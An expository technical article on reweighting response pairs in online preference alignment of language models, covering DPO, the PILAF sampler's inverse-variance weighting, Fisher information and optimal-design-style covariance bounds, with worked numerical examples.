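# Reweighting sampled responses in online preference alignment of language models, and how it relates to optimal experimental design

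## Background: learning from comparisons, and how much one comparison tells

Online preference alignment trains a language model on judgements of its own output. The model writes two responses to a prompt, an annotator picks the better one, a training step makes responses like the winner more probable, and the updated model writes the next pair. Reweighting the sampled responses means changing how often particular pairs reach the annotator, or how much each judged pair counts in training. Judgements cost money, and judgements on some pairs are much more informative than on others, so the weights affect how good a model can be trained on a fixed budget. Optimal experimental design, an older theory from statistics, addresses the same sort of decision. It deals with where to take a limited number of measurements in order to estimate unknown quantities as precisely as possible.

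The method belongs to a family called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a network to predict text, then fine-tune it on good answers that people have written, and then use comparisons between answers. Written answers are expensive to collect in bulk, and qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct form. Comparing two finished answers is also much easier than writing an ideal one. In the paper's running example, the question is who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such facts go out of date. The annotator preferred the second answer. The training data contain only that preference, which is one bit, and not the reason for it.

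### The loop and its timing

A *policy* $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the fixed starting model, and training penalizes moving away from it. A *comparison* consists of a prompt, two responses, and an annotator's choice of the better one. The *sampler* is the distribution that supplies the two responses.

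Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, write the basic loop as a short algorithm. In each round, the algorithm draws a prompt from a fixed collection, draws two responses independently from the current policy, and obtains a label. It repeats this until it has a batch, then fits a new policy to the batch and uses that policy in the next round. Because it samples from the current policy without any weighting, this loop is the natural baseline for more sophisticated samplers.

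Versions of the loop differ in how often they synchronise the model that generates responses with the model being trained. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, classify them by the number of parameter updates $s$ between synchronisations. In offline training, $s$ is infinite because a frozen model generates every response before training begins. In fully online training, $s=1$, so the current policy generates new pairs at every step. Iterative training lies in between. It generates and labels a large batch, trains on it, and then replaces it with a batch from the updated model.

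The terms "online" and "on-policy" overlap, but online refers to when the data arrive and on-policy to which model generated the responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as pairs from the policy in training or a recent checkpoint of it. One can therefore generate on-policy responses in a single batch before a training run resumes and mix them with older data, as that paper does. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the batched methods people call online are, strictly speaking, only partly online.

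The timing can matter a good deal. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts from real chat logs. A reward model (a network that scores responses) stood in for the annotator, and the best-scoring and worst-scoring responses to each prompt formed the pair. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a stronger language model judges the answers, the win rate was 27.3% before training, 53.2% after offline training and 83.1% after fully online training. Synchronising every ten steps gave 81.6%. On a set of mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, accuracy was 47.4% before training, 53.7% after offline training and 58.7% after fully online training, and synchronising every hundred steps did just as well as every step. So most of the benefit came from refreshing the responses now and then, which suits human annotators because they work in batches.

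Online training does not always do better than offline training. *CroCo* (2026), which tunes models across languages on their own generations, reports an ablation in which offline training gained roughly 0.6 over the baseline on the paper's scale, while online training stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and fluctuated more. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy optimises against live scores from an outside reward model and learns to exploit that model's biases. This is plausible but can't be the full explanation, since the chat experiment of Lanchantin and colleagues also used an outside reward model, and online training won there by thirty points. The outcome presumably depends in large part on which reward model is used and how easily a policy can exploit it.

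### What a label costs

Kim and colleagues attribute the prevalence of offline datasets to the cost and delay of human feedback. An annotator has to read two responses, which may be long, and sometimes has to know the subject. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from a large collection of preference pairs, fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of \$0.10 to \$0.70. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of one human preference higher, at about \$1 to over \$10, compared with less than a cent for a judgement by an AI model. The two human estimates differ by about a factor of ten, probably because annotators differ in expertise and projects differ in what they count as cost.

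Human annotation is also slow. The Skywork team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. A widely used collection of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness has 161,000 training prompts, so labeling one pair per prompt at that rate would take more than a year. A loop that waits for people at every step is infeasible at this scale.

Generating responses needs only computer time, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of responses. Eight responses to a prompt make 28 pairs, and 16 make 120. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) therefore generate more pairs than they can have labeled and select which ones to label.

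The asymmetry shrinks when a model does the labelling, since a label is then another computation. Who labels the pairs also affects how to interpret the experiments. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a reweighted sampler, used a reward model to label the pairs as a proxy for human annotators. If such an experiment finds that a method needs fewer labels, the reduction may not be the same with human annotators, who get tired and label inconsistently.

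### From labels to a policy

To learn from labels one needs a hypothesis about where they come from. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. Each response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$ that nobody observes, and the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = s(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2), \qquad s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $s$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability, and $\Delta$ is the *reward gap*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) justifies this form on the grounds that only the difference in reward should matter and that larger differences should give more reliable preferences. It treats the preference model as a local approximation to a messier process. Under this model, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities exactly unchanged,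 so comparing responses to the same prompt can't reveal the absolute level of the reward, no matter how many comparisons are made.

What should the policy do with the rewards? The usual goal is to maximise the *policy value*

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r^*(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the expected true reward. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The number $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The learner has only an imperfect estimate of the reward, and Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the flaws in that estimate.

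This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this expression into $J$ shows why. For a single prompt, $J(\pi)$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first piece does not depend on the policy and the second vanishes only at $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimum thus keeps the reference policy's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward, steeply if $\beta$ is small. With $\beta=0.1$, the value that Feng and colleagues use, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds against its rival by 2.7, and an advantage of 0.5 multiplies them by about 148.

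The older route to this policy has two stages: fit a reward model to the labels, then run reinforcement learning against it. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does both at once. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward gives $r^*(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. So any policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, amounts to a hypothesis about the reward. DPO reads off the *implicit reward*

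$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and drops the term with $Z(x)$. Dropping it is harmless, because $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and cancels in their difference. It is also a relief: Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note how formidable $Z(x)$ is to compute when the possible responses are so many.

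If $y_w$ is the winner of a comparison and $y_l$ the loser, the DPO loss for that comparison is

$$-\log s\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is the negative log-probability of the annotator's label under the Bradley-Terry model. Minimising its average over the data is maximum likelihood estimation, the standard way to fit a statistical model, and amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

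The DPO loss measures how well the policy accounts for the labels, while $J$ measures how good the policy is. Given perfect data, the same policy optimizes both, but a step that lowers the loss may not raise $J$ by much. Lanchantin and colleagues list this missing guarantee among DPO's drawbacks, and the mismatch motivates much of the work on samplers, including that of Feng and colleagues. The sampler determines which comparisons go into the average, and therefore the direction in which lowering the loss moves the policy. Feng and colleagues propose choosing the sampler so that this direction matches the one that raises $J$.

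### The information in one comparison

Fisher information is the standard measure of how well data can tell nearby parameter settings apart. For a single comparison it takes three lines to derive. Let the label be $a=1$ if the annotator prefers $y_1$ and $a=0$ otherwise, and let $\Delta_\theta$ be the gap in implicit reward. The log-probability of the label is $a\log s(\Delta_\theta)+(1-a)\log(1-s(\Delta_\theta))$. Its derivative with respect to the parameters is

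$$\big(a-s(\Delta_\theta)\big)\,g,\qquad g=\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_1)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_2).$$

Now suppose that some parameter setting reproduces the true reward gaps. At that setting $a-s(\Delta)$ is pure annotator noise, with mean zero and variance $s(\Delta)(1-s(\Delta))$, which happens to equal $s'(\Delta)$, the slope of the sigmoid. Fisher information is the average of the derivative times its own transpose, hence

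$$I = s'(\Delta)\; g\,g^{\top}.$$

The first factor, $s'(\Delta)$, is the *label variance*. It is largest when the two rewards are equal and falls off quickly as they separate.

| Reward gap $\Delta$ | Chance that the first response wins | Label variance $s'(\Delta)$ | Labels needed to match one label at gap 0 (same $g$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
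| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |

The noisiest label is the most informative because the sigmoid is steepest at zero. Raising the gap from 0 to 0.1 moves the chance of winning from 50% to 52.5%, while raising it from 4 to 4.1 moves the chance only from 98.2% to 98.4%. A label at gap 4 is also less noisy, but not by enough to make up for the lower sensitivity. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) use a chess analogy in *Reviving The Classics*, where you learn little about how strong either player is from a match between the world champion and a beginner.

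The decline becomes exponential as the gap grows. The reciprocal $1/s'(\Delta)$ equals $e^{\Delta}+2+e^{-\Delta}$, so when the gap is large, each further unit multiplies the number of labels needed by almost three. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) connects this to a known weakness of learning rewards from comparisons, which is that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the largest reward.

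All these figures assume that the annotator pays full attention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models inattention by multiplying the reward gap inside the sigmoid by an attention factor. When preferences are split nearly evenly, the information a label gives about the gap is proportional to the square of this factor, so an annotator at half attention provides a quarter of the information. If the factor is unknown, we cannot tell from the labels whether the reward gap is small or the annotator is inattentive.

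The second factor in the formula involves the *gradient difference* $g$. In DPO, $g$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Its length measures how strongly the two responses differ along its direction in parameter space. The matrix $g g^{\top}$ has rank one, so a single comparison gives information only along the direction of $g$. Repeating the same comparison gives no information about directions orthogonal to $g$.

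Label variance alone is a poor guide to how informative a comparison is, as near-duplicates show. If two responses differ only by a comma, their rewards are almost equal, so the label is close to a coin flip and its variance is close to its maximum of 0.25. But their gradients are almost equal too, so $g$ is close to zero and the label carries little information. For example, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, correctness and brevity, with true weights 2 and 0 that the learner does not know. A pair that differs by 0.01 in correctness and not at all in brevity has a reward gap of 0.02 and an information of $0.25\times 0.01^2=0.000025$ about the weight on correctness. A pair that differs by 1 in correctness instead has a gap of 2. Its label variance is less than half as large, but its information is 0.105, about 4,200 times as much.

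So there is a tradeoff between the two factors. Feng and colleagues advise looking for responses of similar quality with very different gradients. This is often possible, since two answers can be equally good for different reasons. But when a single feature determines the reward, the only way to lengthen $g$ is to widen the gap. The information $s'(\Delta)g^2$ then peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, so choosing the pairs nearest to a tie would miss the most informative ones. Shen and colleagues accordingly recommend moderate reward differences together with diverse responses.

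### The information matrix

Averaging over the comparisons that a sampler $\mu$ supplies gives the *information matrix*

$$M(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)\sim\mu}\big[\,s'(\Delta)\;g\,g^{\top}\big].$$

Its inverse, divided by the number of labels $n$, approximates the covariance of the estimation error. The inverse describes how much the estimate would typically vary in each direction of parameter space if one repeated the whole exercise with new comparisons and new labels. It is large in directions about which the comparisons provide little information. Shen and colleagues quote this as the classical large-sample result for logistic regression. Feng and colleagues prove a version for an arbitrary sampler, in which the covariance is at most a constant times the inverse, provided some parameter setting reproduces the true reward.

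The two-feature example can also include a pair that differs by 1 in brevity. The true weight on brevity is 0, so this pair has a gap of 0 and a label variance of 0.25. If 1,000 labels are split evenly between this kind of pair and the kind that differs by 1 in correctness, the matrix is diagonal with entries 0.0525 and 0.125. Its inverse has entries of about 19 and 8, which gives standard errors of 0.14 for the weight on correctness and 0.09 for the weight on brevity. If all 1,000 labels go to the brevity pair instead, every label has the maximum variance of 0.25, and the standard error for the weight on brevity falls to 0.06. But the matrix then has a zero on its diagonal and no inverse, so the weight on correctness remains completely unknown.

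For language models, the matrix always has some directions with zero information, because a shift that affects all responses to a prompt equally does not affect comparisons between them. Han and colleagues so restrict the analysis to the directions that the gradient differences span. The matrix can also be too large to work with. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features in the final representation of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. A matrix over those features has about 17 million entries, which is manageable, but one over all the parameters would have about $5\times10^{19}$. Shen and colleagues therefore compute the information only for the last linear layer of a reward model and treat everything below it as fixed.

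Covariance matrices alone don't always show which of two samplers is better, since one may be more accurate in some directions and less accurate in others. Optimal design theory has several criteria for reducing the covariance matrix to a single number. For alignment, the natural concern is how much the errors reduce the policy's value, so an error in a direction that hardly affects the policy matters very little.

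### Where a weight can enter

In the formula for $M(\mu)$, the annotators determine the true rewards and the network determines the gradients. An experimenter can choose only the distribution of comparisons, and can do so at three points in the loop.

One way to make some pairs appear more often is to change how responses are generated. Instead of drawing both responses from the current policy, the sampler can draw from altered versions of it. Feng and colleagues take this approach, and base their sampler on the weight $1/s'(\Delta)$, the inverse of the label variance. This takes extra computation per response but no additional labels.

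Another choice is which generated pairs to label. Han and colleagues have the reference policy write a pool of responses for each prompt, define a probability distribution over all the pairs within each pool, and draw the $n$ comparisons for the annotators from that distribution. This suits people who label in large batches, because they can select every pair before labeling any. But the method can only select among responses that the policy wrote, and a small pool may contain no informative pair.

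The last option is to multiply each comparison's term in the training loss by a factor $w$, so that a comparison with $w=2$ counts double. Weighting the loss by $w$ under the sampler $\mu$ gives, up to a constant factor, the same expected gradient as sampling pairs in proportion to $w\mu$ with an unweighted loss. The two can also be combined, and the theoretical version of the method of Feng and colleagues uses both an altered sampler and a weight for each prompt in the loss. Weighting the loss is the cheapest option because it works on existing data. But it is applied after the labelling budget has been spent, and it doesn't average out an annotator's inconsistency as ten labels on an informative pair would, since giving one label a weight of ten also multiplies its noise by ten.

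## The inverse-variance weight and the sampler that produces it

The weight $1/s'(\Delta)$ comes from comparing the gradient of the DPO loss, which training follows, with the gradient of the policy value $J$, which nobody can compute because it involves the true reward. Both gradients are averages over pairs of responses, and they differ mainly in one factor per pair. Feng and colleagues approximately cancel that factor by changing how often each pair is sampled.

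### Two gradients

In the derivation of Fisher information, a single label $a$ contributed $(a-s(\Delta_\theta))\,g$ to the gradient of the log-likelihood. Averaging over the label replaces $a$ with $s(\Delta)$, and DPO minimises the negative log-likelihood, so for pairs from a sampler $\mu$ the gradient of its loss is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\,\big(s(\Delta)-s(\Delta_\theta)\big)\,g\,\big].$$

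Each pair moves the parameters along its gradient difference $g$, scaled by the error in the policy's predicted win probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves the same expression as a lemma.

The gradient of $J$ takes a little more work. For one prompt, the penalty in $J$ is $\beta$ times the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is just the average implicit reward. So

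$$J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r^*(y)-r_\theta(y)\big].$$

A change in $\theta$ affects this average through the probabilities of the responses and through $r_\theta$ itself. The second effect is zero on average, because $\nabla r_\theta=\beta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ and the probabilities always sum to one. The first effect gives

$$\nabla J=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r^*(y)-r_\theta(y))\,\nabla r_\theta(y)\big].$$

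Since $\nabla r_\theta$ has mean zero, the expectation on the right is a covariance. The covariance of two quantities equals half the average product of their differences over two independent draws, hence

$$\nabla J(\pi_\theta)=\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,(\Delta-\Delta_\theta)\,g\,\big].$$

With several prompts, $J$ also averages over them. Defining $J$ requires no comparisons, but its gradient has the form of an average over comparisons. $J$ differs from the DPO loss in that it responds to errors in the reward gap rather than in the win probability.

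Suppose the policy underestimates two reward gaps by 0.5 each, estimating one as 0 when it is 0.5 and the other as 4 when it is 4.5. In the gradient of $J$, both errors count as 0.5. In the DPO gradient, the first counts as 0.122, because the true win probability is 62% and the policy predicts 50%. The second counts as 0.007, because the true probability is 98.9% and the policy predicts 98.2%. So if both pairs come up equally often, the first error contributes more than 17 times as much to the DPO gradient as the second, although both matter equally for the policy's value.

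### Dividing by the slope

For a small error, the difference between two values of the sigmoid is its slope times the difference between the inputs:

$$s(\Delta)-s(\Delta_\theta)\;\approx\;s'(\Delta_\theta)\,(\Delta-\Delta_\theta).$$

If both responses come from the current policy, the DPO gradient is therefore roughly the gradient of $J$ with each pair shrunk by $s'(\Delta_\theta)$, the label variance that the policy predicts. To undo the shrinking, one can draw each pair with a probability proportional to

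$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)\,\pi_\theta(y_2)}{s'(\Delta_\theta)}.$$

The slope then cancels, and the expected DPO step points in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, to first order. In the example, dividing 0.122 and 0.007 by their slopes gives 0.49 and 0.40. A perfect correction would give 0.5 for both, but the two errors now count almost equally.

The weight uses the implicit gap $\Delta_\theta$ rather than the true gap. Computing $\Delta_\theta$ requires only the policy and the reference policy, so the sampler can choose pairs before anyone has labelled them. But if the policy's implicit rewards are wrong, the weights are wrong too.

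Slightly before PILAF, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) also drew pairs in proportion to $1/s'$ in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, for policies with a separate parameter for every response. One version of their sampler uses the true reward, which makes it useful only for theory, and the other uses the implicit reward. They wanted faster convergence, which the weight achieves by cancelling the first-order part of the remaining error at each step. Feng and colleagues describe this earlier formula as based on intuition, which seems unfair because its proofs rely mainly on the same Taylor expansion. Shi, Zhou and Du apply the weight to pairs drawn uniformly from all responses, whereas Feng and colleagues apply it to pairs from the current policy. The gradient of $J$ is an average over the current policy, so only Feng and colleagues' choice reproduces it for an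 arbitrary network.

### T-PILAF: a mixture of two kinds of draw

A language model generates one response at a time, so it can't enumerate all pairs of responses and pick one according to a formula. It can still sample pairs with the inverse-variance weight because of the identity $1/s'(z)=2+e^{z}+e^{-z}$ from the background section. With $z=r_\theta(y_1)-r_\theta(y_2)$, each exponential is the product of a factor that depends only on $y_1$ and one that depends only on $y_2$. The target distribution is therefore a mixture of three components, in each of which the two responses can be drawn separately. The constant 2 gives ordinary pairs from $\pi_\theta$. The term $e^{z}$ gives pairs in which the first response comes from $\pi_\theta$ tilted towards high implicit reward and the second from $\pi_\theta$ tilted towards low implicit reward. The term $e^{-z}$ gives the same pairs in the opposite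 order.

Feng and colleagues define the two tilted policies as

$$\pi_\theta^{+}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)}}{Z^{+}(x)},\qquad \pi_\theta^{-}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-r_\theta(x,y)}}{Z^{-}(x)},$$

where $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ make the probabilities sum to one. Because $e^{r_\theta}=(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^\beta$, the first is proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1+\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-\beta}$ and the second to $\pi_\theta^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}$. So $\pi_\theta^+$ goes further in the direction in which training has already moved the policy, and $\pi_\theta^-$ goes part of the way back to the reference policy. If $\beta$ were 1, $\pi_\theta^-$ would be the reference policy itself. This is the interpolation in the name PILAF, which stands for Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback. The prefix in T-PILAF marks the theoretical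 version, which works as follows for a prompt $x$:

1. With probability $p_0(x)=\dfrac{Z^+(x)Z^-(x)}{1+Z^+(x)Z^-(x)}$, draw one response from $\pi_\theta^+$ and the other from $\pi_\theta^-$.
2. Otherwise, draw both responses from $\pi_\theta$.
3. After labelling, multiply the loss for this comparison by $w(x)=\dfrac{1+Z^+(x)Z^-(x)}{\bar Z}$, where $\bar Z=1+\mathbb{E}_x[Z^+(x)Z^-(x)]$.

The mixing probability follows from adding up the terms. Summed over all pairs, the constant term has total mass 2 and the two exponential terms have mass $Z^+Z^-$ each, so ordinary and tilted draws must occur in the ratio $1:Z^+Z^-$. If we ignore the order of the two responses, the resulting distribution is

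$$\bar\mu(y_1,y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{2\,(1+Z^+(x)Z^-(x))}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{s'(\Delta_\theta)}.$$

The first fraction does not affect the choice between pairs for the same prompt, but it is smaller for prompts whose responses differ widely in implicit reward. Without the prompt weight $w(x)$, those prompts would have too little influence on the overall gradient. The weights average to 1 over prompts, so they redistribute influence without changing the total.

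The product $Z^+Z^-$ is at least 1 by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, so tilted draws make up at least half of the total. It equals 1 only when all responses to a prompt have the same implicit reward. This happens at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy and every implicit reward is zero. The tilted policies then equal the current one, so T-PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling. Feng and colleagues therefore start their comparison of iterative methods in the second round. The practical algorithm, PILAF, sets both normalising constants to 1 to avoid computing them, which fixes the share of tilted draws at one half.

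### Three responses

Consider a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. The current policy gives each a probability of one third, and their implicit rewards are 0, 1 and 2. (Adding a constant to all three would make no difference, because it would multiply $Z^+$ and divide $Z^-$ by the same factor.) The normalising constants are

$$Z^+=\frac{1+e+e^2}{3}\approx 3.70,\qquad Z^-=\frac{1+e^{-1}+e^{-2}}{3}\approx 0.50.$$

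Their product is 1.86, so the probability of a tilted draw is $1.86/2.86=0.65$. The upward-tilted policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%, and the downward-tilted policy gives them 67%, 24% and 9%. A tilted draw therefore produces A and C, in either order, 45% of the time, compared with 22% for an ordinary draw.

Sometimes both draws produce the same response, and the comparison then teaches nothing. This happens in 33% of ordinary draws and in 23% of draws from the mixture. Among pairs of distinct responses, the shares change like this:

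| Pair | Implicit gap | Share, ordinary sampling | Weight $1/s'$ | Share, T-PILAF | Label variance $s'$ | T-PILAF share × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 33% | 5.09 | 26% | 0.197 | 0.051 |
| B and C | 1 | 33% | 5.09 | 26% | 0.197 | 0.051 |
| A and C | 2 | 33% | 9.52 | 48% | 0.105 | 0.051 |

The label for A and C has the lowest variance, so the sampler draws that pair more often. Multiplying by the variance makes all three pairs count equally again, as the last column shows. This assumes that the implicit gaps are correct.

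The effect on training appears when the policy's reward estimates contain an error. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3, so that the policy underestimates C by 1 but has the correct gap between A and B. Suppose also that each response has its own adjustable log-probability. The gradient of $J$ then raises C and lowers A and B equally, which preserves the correct gap between them. The expected step of ordinary DPO instead lowers B about twice as much as A, because the error in the win probability is 0.150 for the pair B and C but only 0.072 for the pair A and C. This makes the gap between A and B wrong, and later steps have to correct it. With T-PILAF, the decreases in B and A are in the ratio 0.76 to 0.68, so B falls only 11% more than A.

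That remaining 11% comes from the Taylor expansion. If the policy underestimates C by 0.1 instead of 1, the discrepancy under T-PILAF shrinks to 1.5%. Under ordinary sampling it barely shrinks, and B still falls 1.9 times as much as A.

In the example, T-PILAF also collects the extra labels for the most lopsided pair, which is in tension with Feng and colleagues' advice to compare responses of similar quality. Their advice concerns how informative a single label is, other things being equal, while the weight compensates for less informative labels. A sampler designed to get the most information per label could well choose differently.

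### Gradient alignment and the second-order term

Theorem 4.1 in the PILAF paper states the general result. With pairs and weights from T-PILAF,

$$\nabla L(\theta)=-\frac{\beta}{\bar Z}\,\nabla J(\pi_\theta)+T_2,$$

so a step that lowers the loss raises $J$, apart from a remainder $T_2$. The theorem doesn't require that the policy class contain the optimal policy. It requires only that true and implicit rewards stay between $-R$ and $R$ and that the gradient of the implicit reward have length at most $G$. The remainder then satisfies

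$$\|T_2\|\;\le\;\frac{0.1\,(1+e^{2R})\,G}{\bar Z}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(\Delta-\Delta_\theta)^2\big].$$

Feng and colleagues call this a minor second-order error. It is minor when the implicit gaps are close to the true ones, because it shrinks with the square of the difference between them, while the main term shrinks only in proportion to the difference. But the factor $0.1(1+e^{2R})$ is 0.8 for $R=1$, 5.6 for $R=2$ and about 2,200 for $R=5$. This factor comes from an upper bound, which may be far too pessimistic, but the error can also be large for a single pair. If the policy puts the gap at 0 and the truth is 4, the reweighted force is 1.9 instead of 4, so progress is slow but in the right direction. If the policy puts the gap at 4 and the truth is 0, the force is $-27$ instead of $-4$. The weight is therefore most dangerous when the policy is confident and wrong,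 because it then multiplies a pair's influence on the mistaken assumption that the label is predictable.

Shi, Zhou and Du guard against this in the version of their method for noisy gradients. When a tilted draw produces a pair whose implicit gap exceeds 1, their sampler discards it with a probability that rises with the gap. This caps the tilted part of the weight at its value for a gap of 1, whereas T-PILAF has no cap.

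Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove a version of the alignment result for the objective itself. For each prompt, the DPO loss under this sampler has the same gradient as $-J$ plus a remainder, up to a positive factor. They warn that the remainder can become substantial if rewards are large or the policy fits them badly, and that training may then converge slowly or diverge. They tested this by training a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on a safety dataset, with the reward multiplied by 0.4, 1 or 4. Online DPO fell further behind two-stage RLHF as the scale grew. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence that the remainder is the cause, because at a fixed $\beta$ a larger reward also moves the optimal policy further from the reference policy, which makes the task harder in other ways.

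When no policy in the class can reproduce the true reward gaps, the errors never reach zero, and neither does the bound on the remainder $T_2$. Training can then stop at a point where $\nabla L=0$ but $\nabla J\neq 0$. Shi, Song and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO with the PILAF sampler ends with the same value as ordinary DPO, and both do worse than reinforcement learning against a correct reward model.

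The theorem guarantees the alignment only for the policy that generated the pairs. In fully online training, that is always the current policy. In iterative training, the model takes many steps on one batch, and its implicit gaps move away from those that determined the weights, so the guarantee covers only the first step on each batch.

### Matching the curvature of the policy value

Theorems 4.2 and 4.3 address how much estimation error reduces the value when one collects $n$ comparisons with T-PILAF and fits the parameters until the loss is minimal, instead of following the gradient from an arbitrary policy.

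The cost follows from an identity in the background section: $J(\pi)$ equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Let the fitted parameters differ from the true ones by a small vector $h$. The implicit reward of each response is then off by about $h^\top\nabla r_\theta$, and its log-probability is off by $1/\beta$ times that amount. For two nearby distributions, the KL divergence is half the variance of the difference in log-probability. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives

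$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\,h^\top\Sigma_*\,h,\qquad \Sigma_*=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta r^*(x,y)\big]\Big].$$

The curvature of $J$ at its maximum is $-\Sigma_*/\beta$, which is the first part of Theorem 4.3. An error that changes the rewards of all responses to a prompt equally has zero variance and does not reduce $J$. An error that changes the ranking of responses the optimal policy often produces reduces $J$ substantially, and more so for small $\beta$, because the policy then reacts more sharply to the estimated reward. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) derives the same quadratic form for a reward that is linear in known features, and uses it to decide which estimation errors matter.

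Now compare this with the information matrix, the average of $s'(\Delta)\,g\,g^\top$, here with the prompt weight $w(x)$ as an extra factor. T-PILAF draws pairs in proportion to $1/s'(\Delta_\theta)$. If the implicit gaps are correct, the two slopes cancel, and what remains is the average of $g\,g^\top$ over pairs from the policy, divided by $2\bar Z$. The average of $g\,g^\top$ over two independent draws is twice a covariance matrix, so the result is

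$$M=\frac{1}{\bar Z}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta r^*(x,y)\big]\Big].$$

This is $\Sigma_*$ apart from the constant, with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. The labels are then most precise about the directions in which an error reduces the value most. Ordinary sampling gives a similar matrix that still includes the slopes, so it provides too little information about directions that appear mainly in pairs with large reward gaps.

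Theorem 4.2 turns this into a statement about the estimate. As $n$ grows, $\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$ approaches a normal distribution whose covariance $\Omega$ satisfies

$$\Omega\;\preceq\;C_1\,\Sigma_*^{-1}.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the variance in every direction is at most the value given by the right-hand side. The theorem assumes that some parameter setting $\theta^*$ reproduces the true reward (realisability) and that the implicit reward varies smoothly with the parameters. It also assumes that the fitted parameters converge to $\theta^*$, so it does not establish whether the optimiser would find the right minimum.

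The covariance bound is an inequality for two reasons. The first is that the policy's implicit gaps are inexact. The proof requires a constant $C$ such that $s'(\Delta_\theta)\le C\,s'(\Delta)$ for every pair. If the policy's implicit gap is 0 for a pair whose true gap is 4, $C$ must be at least 14. The guarantee is therefore weak early in training, when the policy hasn't yet learned which gaps are large.

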